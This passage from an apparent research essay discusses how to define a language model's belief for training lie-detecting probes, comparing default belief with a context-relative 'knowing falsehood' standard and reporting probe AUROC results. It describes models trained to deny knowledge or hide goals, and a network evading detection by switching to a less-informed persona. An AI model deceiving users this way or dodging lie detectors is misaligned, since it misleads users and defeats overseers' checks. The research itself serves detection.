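Researchers who build lie detectors need a definition of the model's own belief before this question is settled, so they choose one they can test, such as the default belief used by von Klinski and colleagues.

One objection is that default belief is itself a speaker's belief, because the default assistant is a persona. A probe that follows the assistant's views in every context therefore supports a version of the speaker-belief reading in which the speaker is always the assistant. Calling those views "the model's belief" assumes that the assistant has a special status, an assumption that Lindsey questions.

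Default belief can serve as a label for training and testing probes even if the assistant is just one more character. The safety reason for using this standard still holds, because a false answer can harm the user whether or not there is a believer behind it.

Default belief also has a practical weakness, because it relies on the assistant to be honest when it has no incentive to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained models to deny what they knew about the user. Researchers who don't know about such training will record a consistent denial as the model's default belief and count it as honest.

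Marks and colleagues describe how a network could mislead a user without any persona lying. Suppose the network can simulate one persona who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to the less informed persona whenever the Olympics come up, who would sincerely say that it doesn't know. In the second case, a detector that looks for a persona contradicting its own beliefs would find nothing.

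### Belief relative to a context

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a definition that depends less on the assistant. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, which are responses that assert something the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the response, including its written reasoning. They count a model as believing a statement in a context if at least one of these conditions holds:

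- *Contextual evidence.* The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a result from a software tool.
- *Neutral elicitation.* Something in the context puts pressure on the model to deny the statement, and the model affirms it once the researchers remove that pressure with as small a change as possible.
- *Training-instilled belief.* The model predicts some body of training text well, and it could not do so without having internalized that the statement is true.

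The first condition covers beliefs that default belief leaves out. The default assistant has no prior view about when a user's flight leaves, but if a tool reports that it leaves at six and the model tells the user seven, the model has said something it believes is false. This holds even if the tool was wrong and the flight leaves at seven, because the standard is what the model believes.

Researchers can use the last condition to expose a trained denial if they know what the training text contained. But the condition depends on the first step of the argument for a shared estimate. To predict well, a model may need to represent what informed writers think without having to accept it as true.

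The definition has been useful in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, usually one that the context reveals. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, when only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, their most complex probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Cooney and colleagues' detectors had done badly in this kind of test. The probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers, so its success doesn't show that a single truth direction would work as well.

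### The astronomer under each standard

Suppose that a model playing the Ptolemaic astronomer says, "The Sun goes round the Earth," and a probe classifies the statement as true. Whether the probe is right depends on the standard. The table shows how each standard classifies the statement after a one-line role prompt and after a prompt that also contains a tool's report that the Sun goes round the Earth. It assumes that the default assistant knows modern astronomy.

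| Standard | Role prompt only | Role prompt and tool report |
|---|---|---|
| The astronomer's belief | Honest | Honest |
| Default belief | False | False |
| Contextual evidence | No verdict | Honest |
| Neutral elicitation | False | False only if the model gives the modern answer without the role prompt |
| Training-instilled belief | False | False |

With the role prompt alone, default belief and the definition from Hollinsworth and colleagues both imply that the probe has missed a falsehood, assuming the role prompt counts as a form of pressure. Judged by the astronomer's own belief, the probe is correct. The tool report creates a conflict within the Hollinsworth definition, because meeting any one of its conditions is enough for belief. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model believes the Sun goes round the Earth, because of the report, and also believes that it doesn't,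 because of its training. Either answer would then be a knowing falsehood.

A probe can succeed or fail on the same activations, depending on whose beliefs determine the labels. In von Klinski and colleagues' test with both answers after the character's prompt, labelling by the character's beliefs instead of the assistant's reverses every label, so an AUROC of x becomes 1 − x, as in Jayabahu's game. On Llama, their new probe scored 0.976 by the assistant's beliefs, so it would score 0.024 by the characters'. The same switch would raise the Did-You-Lie probe's score from 0.328 to 0.672.
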